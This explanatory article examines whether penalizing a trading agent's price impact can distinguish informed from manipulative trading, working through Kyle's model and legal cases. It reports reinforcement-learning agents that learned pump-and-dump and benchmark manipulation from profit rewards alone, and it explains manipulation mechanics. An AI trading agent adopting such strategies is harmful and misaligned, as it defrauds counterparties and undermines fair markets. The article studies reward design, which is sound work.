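# Telling informative from manipulative price impact when a trading agent is penalized for moving prices

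## What is price impact, and what would a penalty on it measure?

Price impact is the change in an asset's price that a trader's own orders cause. Buying a large block of shares pushes the price up, and selling one pushes it down. For most traders this is a cost, because each purchase makes the next one more expensive. But some traders make money from it, by pushing a price up and then selling at the higher price, or by holding a contract that pays out according to that price. Making money from one's own price impact is the core of what lawyers and economists call price manipulation.

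Programs that learn to trade can discover the same trick. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, put such an agent into a simulated market with one asset and 21 trading steps. It had to start and finish with no shares, so it could profit only from the way its own orders moved the price. After 500 practice rounds, without having been told what a pump-and-dump was, it had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last. This made money when the asset's ordinary price swings were moderate, but at the highest volatility they tried, even strategies computed from the true market parameters earned no statistically significant profit. The reward as they wrote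 it also helped the agent by favoring buying at each step, and with the sign flipped the agent sold first. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, had earlier used reinforcement learning to generate strategies that manipulate a benchmark price in simulation.

One remedy would be to deduct from the agent's reward when it moves the price. But traders with private information also move prices, and their trading is a large part of how that information gets into prices, a process economists call price discovery.

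### Who trades, and how a trade moves a price

Most shares trade on electronic limit order books. A limit order is a standing commitment to buy or sell up to a set number of shares at a set price. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best price available, and the exchange's computer matches it with limit orders on the other side. The bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, the ask is the lowest price a seller is offering, and the spread is the difference between them. A large market order to buy uses up the shares offered at the ask, then takes shares offered at higher prices.

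Many of the orders in the order book come from market makers, firms that quote a bid and an ask all day and earn the spread between them. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) explains that a market maker generally can't see who it is trading with. On average, it loses money to informed traders, who have information that lets them estimate the asset's value more accurately than the current price does. It makes the money back from uninformed traders, who buy because they have savings to invest, or sell because they need cash or want a different mix of risks. Fox and colleagues reserve the term "noise trader" for people who wrongly believe they have news, but much of the theory uses it for anyone who trades without information.

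Some of the impact of an order fades and some may stay. Permanent impact is the part that does not fade after the trading stops; temporary impact is the rest. (*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) cuts it more finely, with "temporary" for the impact during execution and "transient" for the part that afterwards decays to zero.) The market in which Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their agent shows the distinction in two lines. If the agent trades v shares at step t, then

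market price: S(t) = S(t−1) + f(v) + random noise

price the agent gets: S(t−1) + κv

The term f(v) changes the market price permanently, while κv affects only the current trade. In this model, f is proportional to v^0.1, so it rises very slowly with trade size. Twenty purchases of one share each therefore raise the market price about fifteen times as much as one sale of twenty shares lowers it, and the agent's strategy exploits this asymmetry. The impact is permanent even though nobody in the model has any information about the asset, so permanent impact alone does not prove that a trader was informed.

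*Price Impact* (Bouchaud, 2017), a short survey, reports that measured impact in real markets is neither proportional to order size nor permanent, and that a linear and permanent model may make sense only after averaging over days. For a firm's own large orders, a common rule is that impact is roughly the asset's volatility times the square root of the order's share of trading volume. By that rule, an order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by about a tenth of a typical day's swing.

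### Three explanations

Buying is correlated with price rises, and selling with price falls. This correlation is easy to show in data but surprisingly hard to interpret, and Bouchaud gives three explanations for it.

On the forecasting account, traders foresee a price move and trade before it happens. For example, a trader might read a crop report early and buy wheat a minute before everybody else does. The price then rises, but it would have risen just as far without the purchase. On this account, a trade made for no reason would show no correlation with later prices.

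On the revelation account, the order itself conveys information. When market makers see more buying than selling, they suspect that some of the buyers know something, and they raise their quotes. Since they cannot tell which orders are informed, they have to respond a little to every order, including those based on no information.

The mechanical account of price impact doesn't require any trader to have information. Even if all orders arrive at random, adding one purchase while holding everything else fixed raises the price on average. Bouchaud remarks that if impact is only this mechanical effect, the idea of trades "revealing information" may be a self-fulfilling prophecy that would come true even in a market with no informed traders.

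He quotes the economist Joel Hasbrouck's view that it is more accurate to say that orders "forecast" prices than that they impact them. The difference matters when designing a penalty, because an agent that merely forecasts prices has changed nothing and should not be penalized. If an agent's orders change other people's quotes or use up the shares on offer, a penalty on impact would apply under both the revelation account and the mechanical account.

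### Why measure impact instead of intent

The law usually distinguishes good price moves from bad ones by what the trader was trying to do. Section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security or affects its price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Fox and colleagues point out that nearly any trading strategy creates active trading or affects the price, so whether it is illegal depends almost entirely on its purpose. They would excuse a trader who profited from a lopsided price response she didn't know about, even if her trades looked exactly like a manipulator's.

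Purpose is hard to prove even with people. In one case, the Securities and Exchange Commission had recordings of two brothers urging their agents to "clobber" a company's stock. A trained agent would not leave that kind of evidence. It has a reward function and numerical weights, and it is unclear what in either would count as a purpose. The people who built it may have asked only for profit. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (June 2026), the securities lawyer Joe Hall observes that the doctrine of manipulation presupposes an actor who means to mislead the market, and that AI agents threaten this assumption in a particularly direct way.

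Tsaknaki and colleagues call for careful design of reward functions but do not propose a particular one. A penalty on price impact is an obvious candidate because one can compute price impact without knowing what the trader intended.

### The gap and the penalty

Write P for the observed price and P0 for the no-agent price, the price that would have prevailed had the agent not traded. The gap is

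G = P − P0.

Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026) define market impact this way in *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes*, and they require the two prices to belong to the same market on the same day, with the same outside shocks. If P0 came from a fresh simulation with different random events, the difference would mix the trader's effect with unrelated noise. A simulator can avoid this by running the market twice on the same random draws, once with the agent and once without. In a real market, only one of the two price paths happens, so P0 has to come from a model.

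The comparison removes any price move that the agent's information would have caused anyway, since that move is in both P and P0. *Microstructure Modes* (2024) makes the same distinction between the impact of executing an order and the observed impact, which also includes the effect of whatever motivated the trade. But G can still reflect the agent's information. When market makers raise their quotes because they saw the agent buy, that increase is part of G, and it may be how the agent's knowledge reaches the price.

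A gap penalty is a deduction that depends on G and on nothing else. The simplest version makes the agent's reward

R = profit − c × G²,

where c is a number that the designer picks. Suppose the price is 101, the no-agent price is 100, and c = 2. Then G = 1 and the deduction is 2 × 1² = 2, so an agent with a profit of 5 keeps a reward of 3. Because of the square, pushing the price down costs as much as pushing it up, and large gaps cost far more than small ones: a gap of 2 costs 8, while a gap of 0.1 costs 0.02.

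In an example from Fox and colleagues, a manipulator named Mani buys 1,000 shares of NetSuite every day for ten days. The bid and ask start at $10.00 and $10.10, and there is no news. Market makers worry that the extra buying comes from someone with private information, so they raise both quotes by 10 cents a day, to $11.00 and $11.10. Without Mani's trades, the quotes would have stayed roughly where they began, so by the tenth day his buying has raised them by about $1. He then sells 1,000 shares a day, and the quotes fall by only 5 cents a day. His average selling price is therefore higher than his average purchase price, and Fox and colleagues put his profit at $2,000.

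Suppose the designer charges him c × G² at the end of each of the twenty days. The squared gaps add up to about 9.3, so with c = 2 he loses less than $19 of his $2,000. c would have to be about 215 to make the scheme unprofitable. A suitable c depends on how much the agent trades and how often the designer applies the charge, so a value that looks strict in a small example can be trivial in a larger one.

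### What the gap leaves out

Let V be the asset's value, which for a share means the cash it will bring its holders in future, discounted to the present. In the earlier example, the price was 101 and would have been 100 without the agent. If the asset is really worth 103, the agent's buying cut the market's error from 3 to 2. If it is worth 100, the same buying created an error of 1. The deduction is 2 in both cases because P − P0 does not include V. G therefore measures how far the agent moved the price, but not whether the move made the price more accurate.

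Impact is informative when it brings the price closer to value on average because the trader knows something the market does not. Informed traders are sometimes wrong, so not every such trade improves the price. Impact is manipulative when the trader has no information about value and seeks to profit from the price move itself. A penalty may be unable to tell the two apart by size. Bouchaud argues that on an anonymous market, informed and uninformed trades executed in similar ways must have statistically the same impact. *The short-term price impact of trades is universal* (2017) supports this with private data from one investment firm, Capital Fund Management, whose trades had about the same short-term impact as other traders'.

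Much trading fits neither description. Pension funds invest their members' contributions, companies hedge, and investors sell shares to pay for a house. These trades are lawful, carry no information about value, and are not meant to move prices, but they move them anyway. We can call this liquidity-driven impact.

Suppose a pension fund buys 10,000 NetSuite shares at the same pace as Mani, only because it has money to invest. Market makers cannot tell it from Mani and raise their quotes in the same way. By the tenth day the squared gaps add up to 3.85, and with the c of 215 needed to stop Mani, the fund would owe about $828. Comparing the price with V would not help the fund either, since in both cases the midpoint of the quotes rose from $10.05 to $11.05 with no news to justify it. The difference is that the fund pays about $4,500 more for its shares than they would have cost at the opening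 ask, while Mani's whole profit comes from selling at prices that his own buying had raised.

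## Why does an informed trader's order move the price toward value?

Neither Mani nor the pension fund knew anything about NetSuite's value, but suppose a buyer does. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives what is still the standard account of how her order affects the price. Its market has one informed trader, many noise traders, and market makers.

### One round of trading

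In the simplest version, people trade once and then the asset pays its value v. Before trading, everybody believes that v is normally distributed with mean p0 and variance S, so the price starts at p0. This starting price can differ from the no-agent price P0.

The informed trader learns v and orders x shares, where a negative x is a sale. At the same time, noise traders place random orders that add up to u, which is normally distributed with mean zero and variance s² and is independent of v. The market makers see only the total, y = x + u, then set a price p and take the other side of the trade. They set p equal to their best estimate of v given y, because a rival would undercut any market maker who asked buyers for more.

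The informed trader's best order depends on how the market makers set prices, and their best price depends on how she trades. Kyle looks for an equilibrium, a pair of rules in which each is the best response to the other. Start by supposing that the market makers use a straight line:

p = p0 + λy

Here λ (lambda) is the impact coefficient, the price change per unit of net order flow. The informed trader's profit is (v − p)x. She doesn't know u, but she expects it to be zero, so her expected profit is

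(v − p0 − λx)x.

Buying more shares gives her more to profit from, but it also raises the price she pays on all of them. The derivative of this expression is v − p0 − 2λx, and setting it to zero gives her best order:

x = (v − p0)/(2λ)

Now take the market makers' side. They don't know v, but they know how she trades. Write β for 1/(2λ), so that y = β(v − p0) + u. With normal distributions, the best estimate of v is a straight line in y, and its slope is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

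λ = βS/(β²S + s²)

Substituting β = 1/(2λ) and simplifying leaves λ² = S/(4s²), so

λ = √S/(2s).

An order moves the price more when the informed trader is likely to know something important (large S), and less when heavy noise trading can hide the informed trader's orders (large s).

The informed trader's order moves the price by λx = (v − p0)/2, which is half of the initial mispricing, whatever S and s are. The noise traders also move the price, by λu, but their impact averages to zero. In equilibrium her orders and the noise traders' orders have the same variance, so half of the variance of y comes from her information and half from noise. Once the market makers have seen y, the variance of v therefore falls from S to S/2.

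For example, let S = 1, s = 1, p0 = 100 and v = 101. Then λ = 0.5, she buys x = 1, and her impact is 0.5. She expects to pay 100.50 for something worth 101, a profit of 0.50. If she bought 2 instead, the expected price would be 101 and she would expect to make nothing. If she bought 0.5 or 1.5, she would expect to make 0.375. She moves the expected price only halfway to value because that maximizes her expected profit, and she has no interest in making the price accurate.

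Without her order, and with λ unchanged, the price would be P0 = 100 + 0.5u, so the gap G is 0.5 for every u. With these numbers, her order brings the price closer to v whenever u is below 1.5, which happens about 93% of the time. Above that, she moves the price further from v. For example, if the noise traders buy 2, P0 is already 101, and she pushes the price to 101.50.

Kyle proved that this is the only equilibrium in which both rules are straight lines. Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium*, proved that there are no others, whatever the shape of the rules. Their result depends on the normal distribution, and they cite a variant in which v can take only two values and the pricing rule is far from a straight line. So the exact fraction of one half shouldn't be given much weight.

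### Many rounds

Kyle then divides a trading day into several auctions, with v paid out at the end. Buying in the morning reveals some of what the informed trader knows and raises the prices she will pay in the afternoon, so she holds back. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) shows that in every auction except the last, her order closes less than half of the remaining mispricing. The last auction is the one-round model with the previous price in place of p0.

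For two equally spaced auctions, these equations imply that the informed trader's first order closes 31% of the mispricing and her second closes half of what is left. By the end of the day, 35% of the original variance remains, compared with 50% with one auction and 22% with four.

As the auctions become more frequent, the model approaches continuous trading, and the solution becomes simpler. If t runs from 0 at the open to 1 at the close, then

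λ = √S/s at every moment, and the remaining variance is S(1 − t).

Information enters the price at a constant rate, and the price reaches v as the day ends. In the example, λ is now 1, and the expected price is 100.50 halfway through the day and 101 at the close.

She also has to offset the noise traders' effect on the price. The price ends at v only if total orders satisfy λ(x + u) = v − p0, which here means x + u = 1. If the noise traders' orders cancel out over the day, she buys 1. If they buy 2 on net, she sells 1 on net. Kyle points out that nearly all of the moment-to-moment movement in the price comes from noise traders. She still determines where the price ends up, because her orders keep pushing it in the same direction and theirs don't.

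The impact of each order is permanent. If the price tended to fall back after people bought, market makers would anticipate the drop and raise the price by less in the first place. But in real markets, purchases tend to follow purchases. Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo (2008), in *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand*, examined 580,000 trades in Vodafone shares and could still detect this correlation after 10,000 trades, or about ten days. If every one of those purchases had the same permanent impact, prices would trend predictably, and they mostly don't. Bouchaud describes one way to reconcile persistent buying with unpredictable prices, in which only the surprising part of the order flow moves the price.

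How gradually information enters the price also depends on whether the informed trader is alone. Vives reports that when several traders all know v and trading is frequent enough, the information enters the price almost immediately, since none of them can save it for later while the others are trading on it. If each has a different piece of information, they may hold back and wait for the others to reveal theirs.

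### The gap at the announcement

When v becomes public, everybody will trade at v, whether or not the informed trader was ever there. The observed price and the no-agent price are therefore equal from then on. In the example, with noise orders that cancel out:

| | Observed price | No-agent price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, before the announcement | 100.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| One round, after | 101 | 101 | 0 |
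| Continuous trading, just before | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| Continuous trading, after | 101 | 101 | 0 |

The gap between the observed price and the no-agent price closes because the no-agent price jumps up to v. The observed price does not fall back, and under continuous trading it doesn't move at all. If a manipulator with no information had placed the same order, the observed price would have to move instead. The informed trader's impact can therefore be permanent even though the gap disappears. The price stays where she took it, and would have got there later without her.

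Real traders rarely know v exactly. In *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (2026), the informed trader has only a signal about the value, and the price converges to her best estimate of it. In *Solvability of the Gaussian Kyle model with imperfect information and risk aversion* (2025), the price still jumps when the true value is revealed, but the jump is zero on average. Suppose the price had reached her estimate of 101 and the company then announced news that put the value at 100.60. The price would fall by 40 cents even though her trade was informed and had made the price more accurate. One such fall is weak evidence about whether a trade was informed, but over many trades the falls and rises should cancel out.

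The timing of the announcement also affects how close the price gets to v. Kyle's trader knows when the day ends and can trade so that the price reaches v exactly then. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* studies a market in which the announcement comes at an unpredictable time, so the price may still be some way from v when the announcement is made.

### What accuracy costs

In the one-round example, a noise trader who buys one share raises the price by 0.50, just as the informed trader does, and pays that higher price. On average, the noise traders together lose √S × s/2, which is 0.50 here. The informed trader gains this amount, and the market makers break even. Under continuous trading, the loss and the gain both double. Monteiro and Tourky show that in the one-round model, no other strategy by the informed trader would make the noise traders lose more, provided that market makers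 price correctly in response.

Market makers charge noise traders this much to recover what they lose to the informed trader. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and in this model it is the only reason prices respond to orders. If S is zero, there is no private information, so λ = 0 and anyone could buy any number of shares at p0. Real market makers must also cover order-processing costs and the risk of holding shares, so λ would not fall to zero in a real market. Still, Keller and Tseng (2023) note in *Price Discovery for Derivatives* that price impact is a well-established measure of adverse selection.

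The same cost shows up in the bid-ask spread. Vives describes a model by Glosten and Milgrom in which investors arrive one at a time and trade a single share. Suppose the share is worth either 99 or 101 with equal probability, 20% of arriving investors know which, and the rest buy, sell or do nothing at random. When somebody buys, the share is then more likely to be worth 101 than 99, so a market maker who wants to break even has to ask about 100.27 and, by the same reasoning for sales, bid about 99.73. If 40% are informed, the quotes widen to 100.50 and 99.50. With no informed investors, both would be 100.

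In *Informed Trading and Its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2021) describe a fundamental trade-off between price accuracy and liquidity. Informed trading makes share prices more accurate, which helps capital go to the right companies, but it also makes markets less liquid, so people who trade for other reasons pay more. The trade-off is worse in some markets than in others. If noise trading doubles in Kyle's model, λ halves, the informed trader doubles her order, and the price is exactly as accurate as before. Adding informed traders also may not widen spreads over time. Vives notes that they widen the spread at first but also reveal the value sooner, after which market makers have less to fear from them.

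### What the result depends on

The price moves toward value because market makers set it rationally, at their best estimate of v given the orders they see. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) shows how this can fail in a simulated market where traders and market makers learn by reinforcement. The paper first uses Kyle's model as a benchmark to check that the learning agents reproduce the familiar pattern of price discovery. It then removes the informed trader and leaves one who has to complete a predictable order. The market makers could now anticipate those trades and move their quotes to extreme levels, creating price impact that reflects no information.

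Even rational market makers are right only about orders from the kind of trader they expect. In *Multidimensional stochastic liquidity in Kyle's model of informed trading* (2026), as in Kyle's original model, a trader who considers a different strategy faces the same pricing rule, and prices have to be correct only when she follows the equilibrium strategy. Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo make a related objection, that the price will move toward whatever the informed trader believes the value v to be, whether or not she is right.

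Noise traders are necessary too. Without them, the total order flow y would equal the informed trader's order x, and the market makers could work out the asset's value v from her order and charge her exactly that. She would make no profit, so she would have no reason to spend money finding out what the asset is worth.

She also never has to sell, because the asset pays her v at the end, so she collects its full value without pushing the price back down. Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo argue that this assumption leaves out a lot. If nobody pays out v, she has to sell to take her profit, and if the price responds to sales as it does to purchases, her selling will undo her impact and leave her with a loss.

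Finally, her only profit is (v − p)x. She has no external position, meaning a holding outside this market whose payoff depends on its price. Buying is therefore worthwhile only when v is above the price she expects to pay, which makes her orders informative. If she also held a contract that paid more when the price rose, she would have a reason to buy even when v = p0.

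## How can a trade without information have the same impact?

Suppose the trader in Kyle's one-round market knows nothing about v but holds h contracts outside that market, each paying her the difference between the market price p and the starting price p0. These contracts are roughly like cash-settled futures, where the losing side pays the winning side at expiry and nobody delivers any shares.

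If she buys x shares, she raises the expected price by λx and gains hλx on her contracts. She loses money on the shares themselves, because she pays p0 + λx for each and they are worth p0 on average. Her expected profit is

hλx − λx² = (hλ − λx)x.

The informed trader's expected profit was (v − p0 − λx)x. The contract holder's has the same form, with hλ in place of v − p0, so the contract holder's best order is x = h/2. An uninformed trader who holds (v − p0)/λ contracts therefore has the same expected profit function as the informed trader and places the same order.

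### A matched pair

This example uses the earlier numbers, p0 = 100 and λ = 0.5. The informed trader knows that v = 101. Her uninformed double holds 2 contracts. Noise orders average zero, so the prices below are expected prices.

| | Informed trader | Contract holder |
|---|---|---|
| Order | buys 1 | buys 1 |
| Observed price | 100.50 | 100.50 |
| No-agent price | 100 | 100 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.50 |
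| Profit on the share | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Profit on the contracts | none held | 1.00 |
| Total profit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Price once v is public | 101 | 100 on average |

Any given order earns the same expected profit in either role, so a program that learned from these rewards would face the same problem in both. A gap penalty would also be the same for both traders, c × 0.25.

The two trades differ in what happens when v becomes public, but only on average. The contract holder's purchase is unrelated to v, so it sometimes brings the price closer to v by chance. If the noise orders cancel out, this happens whenever v is above 100.25, which is about 40% of the time.

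### When market makers expect manipulation

The match assumes that the market makers keep λ at 0.5, as if nobody held such contracts. Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi dropped this assumption in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (1992). Cash settlement prevents the classic futures manipulation, in which somebody buys up the goods that sellers have promised to deliver, but Kumar and Seppi showed that it leaves another kind possible. In their model, uninformed traders take a futures position and then trade the underlying asset to move the settlement price. These traders profit on average even though the market makers know that such manipulation occurs, but their profits shrink toward zero as more manipulators compete.

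A small change to Kyle's model shows why the market makers' awareness isn't enough. In this version, the informed trader and the contract holder trade in the same market. The market makers know that h is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 4, but they don't know h itself. The contract holder orders h/2 whatever λ is, so her order has variance 1 and contains no information about v. For the market makers, her order is added noise, which raises the noise variance from 1 to 2 and lowers λ from 0.5 to about 0.35.

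Someone with 2 contracts still buys 1 share, but she now moves the expected price by 35 cents and expects to make 35 cents. The informed trader buys 1.41 shares instead of 1, and the price stays as accurate as before, as it would with any extra noise trading.

The trader's profit depends on keeping h, the size of her external position, secret. If the market makers can see h, they expect her purchase and subtract it before setting the price. In equilibrium, a trader with 2 contracts then buys 2 shares, the expected price stays at 100, and she makes nothing. If she didn't buy, the market makers would mistake the missing purchase for bad news, the expected price would be 99, and she would lose 2 on her contracts.

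Fox and colleagues also conclude that this kind of manipulation doesn't give market makers a reason to widen their spreads, since they see the manipulator as another uninformed customer. Those on the other side of the contract lose the money.

In one case from the 1980s, the investors Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held about 6.7 million shares of Gulf & Western. The company's chairman had told Boesky that it would buy back his block only at the current New York Stock Exchange price. One morning, a trader named John Mulheren bought 75,000 shares, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Within ten minutes, Boesky and Icahn accepted the offer. The extra 25 cents a share brought them about $1.68 million, while Mulheren lost $64,406 on his shares. A jury convicted Mulheren, believing that he had bought the shares as a favor to Boesky, but an appeals court later reversed the conviction.

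The volume of contracts that settle on a benchmark price is often much larger than the volume of trades that determine the benchmark, so a trader can lose money on every share she buys and still make a large profit overall.

### An agent that trades at a loss

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a trader in this position. Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator trade a single asset through a limit order book for 10,000 time steps. The asset's value fluctuates around 100,000. Each trader arrives about once every 200 steps, gets a noisy reading of the value, and submits an order for one unit. Nobody can hold or owe more than ten units. At the end, the simulation computes a benchmark, the average price of all the trades.

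The ordinary traders care only about what they make in this market. The manipulator's payoff also includes 40 times the benchmark, or minus 40 times the benchmark in runs where it gains from a lower one. When it gains from a higher benchmark, each one-point rise is worth 40 points to it, four times what it could make from a one-point rise in the asset's price on the largest position it can hold.

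In this version, the manipulator follows a hand-written rule. It works out its order price as an ordinary trader would, then shifts it by a fixed amount in the direction that helps its benchmark position. The available shifts were 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000. Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies from which no trader would gain by switching to another available strategy. They studied three kinds of market, which differed in how much the asset's value fluctuated and how well traders could observe it. In each, they found an equilibrium where the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500, or 2.5% of the asset's average value. The manipulator could have chosen 5,000, but offering to buy at higher prices also makes the purchases more expensive.

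The manipulator did worse in the market than it would have by trading honestly, but it gained more than that difference on the benchmark. The ordinary traders gained as a group because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. Their gain was smaller than the manipulator's trading loss. People outside the simulated market who held the opposite side of the benchmark contract lost money.

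The 2022 version by Shearer and Rauterberg added manipulators that learned their strategies through reinforcement learning with a neural network. As before, they earned a lower surplus from trading and a much higher one from the benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites this as a case in which an agent trained to maximize profit learned to mislead other traders about market conditions. The agent was trained on profit that included its benchmark position, with no separate reward for manipulation. An investigator who saw only its trades in the asset would see a trader losing money.

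### A price response that changes

Mani, the manipulator who traded NetSuite shares, had no contracts. He profited only because the quotes rose by 10 cents a day while he bought and fell by 5 cents a day while he sold. If they had fallen by 10 cents a day, he would have sold at an average of $10.55, the same average price he had paid.

The legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in 1991 that a manipulator can't expect to do better than this. If market makers suspect that she knows something when she buys, they should suspect the same when she sells, and their quotes should come back down. She also buys at the ask and sells at the bid, so she loses the spread. Fischel and Ross concluded that manipulation deters itself, so no law against it is needed. Fox and colleagues reply that the response of prices to orders varies over time, sometimes in ways a trader can foresee.

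To see how much this matters, suppose that she buys X shares in many small pieces while the impact coefficient is λ1, then sells them in small pieces while it is λ2. Her purchases raise the price by λ1X in total, so on average she pays λ1X/2 more than the starting price. Her sales then lower it by λ2X, so on average she receives λ1X − λ2X/2 more than the starting price. Before the spread, her profit is

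X(λ1X − λ2X/2 − λ1X/2) = (λ1 − λ2)X²/2.

If λ doesn't change, this profit is zero before the spread, so she loses the cost of the spread. If λ falls, the profit grows with the square of X while the cost of the spread grows only in proportion to X, so with enough money she could profit from even a small fall.

Such a fall may happen when a company reports its earnings. Before the report, market makers worry that buyers have seen the figures, so they respond strongly to orders. Afterwards they have less reason to worry. In Kyle's one-round model, λ is proportional to the square root of the variance of v, so an announcement that removed three quarters of the variance would halve λ, like the drop from 10 cents to 5 in Mani's case. But Fox and colleagues doubt that many people try this. Insiders may really be trading before the report, and if they are selling while the manipulator buys, their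 orders offset the manipulator's. The manipulator then has to buy a huge number of shares to move the price, and still holds them when the bad news comes out.

She might also find that the two sides of the market differ. Some traders leave instructions to buy automatically if the price rises above a certain level, usually to limit their losses on a bet that it would fall. If many of these stop-loss orders sit just above the current price, a few purchases can set off a chain of others. Or the order book may contain few offers to sell but plenty of bids, so her buying moves the price quickly and her selling hardly moves it. In both cases she usually has to send small test orders first, because much of this information is hidden. Fox and colleagues cite work by the economist Adam Clark-Joseph suggesting that such probing is common in commodity futures. The earnings strategy doesn't involve test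 orders, and from the outside it looks just like the trading of an investor who studied the company, bought before the announcement, and sold when it proved her right.

Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale showed in *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992) that an uninformed trader can profit by buying and then selling, even when everyone else is fully rational, as long as the others think she may be informed. They have to take her purchases seriously because a trader with real news would make the same ones. Huberman and Stanzl point out in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004) that Allen and Gale's model limits how much each person can trade, which keeps the manipulation from destroying the equilibrium.

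The price may take a long time to recover, and until it does, Mani's impact looks permanent. When he has sold his last share, the quotes are still 50 cents higher than they would have been without him. They would fall at once if the company announced that it had no undisclosed news. Otherwise, they fall only when later earnings turn out no better than people originally expected, or when other traders become confident that nothing justified the rise, which Fox and colleagues say can't be guaranteed.

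### Impact that is not proportional to size

A manipulator can also profit when the price response never changes. Huberman and Stanzl study a trader who knows exactly how prices respond to orders but otherwise has no better information than anyone else. They define price manipulation as a round trip (a series of trades that adds up to zero shares) with a positive expected profit.

Suppose an order permanently changes the price by the square root of its size, in cents, and the trader trades at the resulting price. The price starts at $10. She buys nine shares one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by 1 cent, so she pays $10.01 for the first and $10.09 for the last. Then she sells all nine at once. The square root of 9 is 3, so the price falls by 3 cents and she gets $10.06 for each share. In total, she pays $90.45 and receives $90.54, a profit of 9 cents, and the price stays 6 cents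 above where it started.

If impact were proportional to size, selling nine shares would undo the effect of buying nine, and she would lose 45 cents. Huberman and Stanzl prove that when permanent impact follows the same rule at all times, only proportional impact rules out profitable round trips. Any other rule allows what they call quasi-arbitrage, a sequence of ever larger round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, both in absolute terms and relative to its risk. Temporary impact doesn't have to be proportional to size.

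Huberman and Stanzl show that Kyle's model doesn't allow manipulation, although the economist Fischer Black had suggested that it does. In that market, a trader with no information and no external position has no profitable trade.

Several studies of real markets had estimated curved impact functions. Huberman and Stanzl conclude that either people can manipulate those markets, or the studies were wrong to assume that impact follows the same rule at all times or that all of it is permanent. The second explanation seems more likely for most markets, because Bouchaud reports that measured impact is not permanent.

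The market in which Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their agent breaks Huberman and Stanzl's rule by design. There, an order of v shares has a permanent impact of θ × v^0.1, with θ = 0.0001, and κ, which sets the temporary cost, is 0.0003. If the agent buys α shares at each of the first 20 steps and sells them all in the last, as it learned to do, its expected profit is

210 × θ × α^1.1 − 420 × κ × α².

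The first term is what it gains by raising the price, and the second is the temporary cost. Buying one share per step would lose about 0.1. The best α for this pattern is about 0.07, which gives an expected profit of about 0.0005. The agent therefore had to learn to trade in small amounts as well as in the right order, and over the course of training its trades did become smaller. Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested the finished strategy in 1,000 new simulations at each of three volatilities:

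| Volatility per step | Average profit | Standard deviation | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0051 | 3.26 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0077 | 2.34 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | 0.0434 | 0.83 |

A t-statistic above about 2 means that luck alone would rarely produce such an average. At the highest volatility, the result could easily be luck. But volatility doesn't appear in the formula for expected profit, so higher volatility makes the profit harder to detect without reducing it. Detecting a true average profit of 0.0005 at the highest volatility would take roughly 30,000 simulations.

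The failure in the bottom row is weak evidence that real markets are too noisy for this trick. Tsaknaki and colleagues took that row's volatility, the highest figure, from real data on Microsoft shares in April 2018. However, they calculated it over the whole life of a large order, about 0.39 of a day, and then applied it at each of the 21 steps. Spread over those steps, it would be about 0.0037 per step, much closer to the middle row.

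The agent was compared with a more traditional method, which estimates the impact parameters from simulated orders and then computes the best strategy. At the middle volatility, 500 orders gave an average estimate of 0.79 for the exponent, whose true value was 0.1, and the resulting strategies lost 0.26 on average. Strategies based on 5,000 orders roughly broke even. The traditional method beat the agent only in the calmest market, and it needed ten times as much data to do so. At the highest volatility, 500 orders gave an estimate of 0.99, which makes the impact function almost a straight line. Somebody who trusted that estimate would have concluded that the market was nearly impossible to manipulate.

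The agent's impact here is permanent and carries no information. Unlike in Kyle's model, there is no asset value v to be announced, so the gap that remains after the agent's last sale never closes.

### Trading that changes the value itself

So far, we have assumed that trading can reveal or obscure v but not change it. Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel dropped this assumption in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (2008). Managers sometimes learn from their own company's share price, because it may reflect things that outside traders know and the managers don't. If the price drops after the company announces a project, the managers may reasonably take this as a warning and cancel the project.

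Suppose a company is worth 100 per share without a new project. The project will add 20 or lose 10, with equal probability, so it is worth 5 on average and the share price starts at 105. A trader who knows nothing about the project sells a share short, which means he borrows it, sells it, and must buy one back later. Market makers suspect bad news and cut the price, so he gets 103. He keeps selling, and the price falls to 100. The managers see the heavy selling, conclude that somebody knows the project is bad, and cancel it. The shares are now worth 100, so he pays 100 to buy back the first share, which he sold for 103.

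The managers and market makers reasoned correctly, since traders with real bad news would have sold in the same way. The market makers set the price at 103 because they thought the project might still go ahead. The short seller knew he would keep selling, which made the project less likely to go ahead.

A trader who buys without information may push the company into a project that it should have rejected, which makes his own shares worth less. Goldstein and Guembel find that uninformed trading of this kind is profitable only for sellers, and they see this as a reason to restrict short sales.

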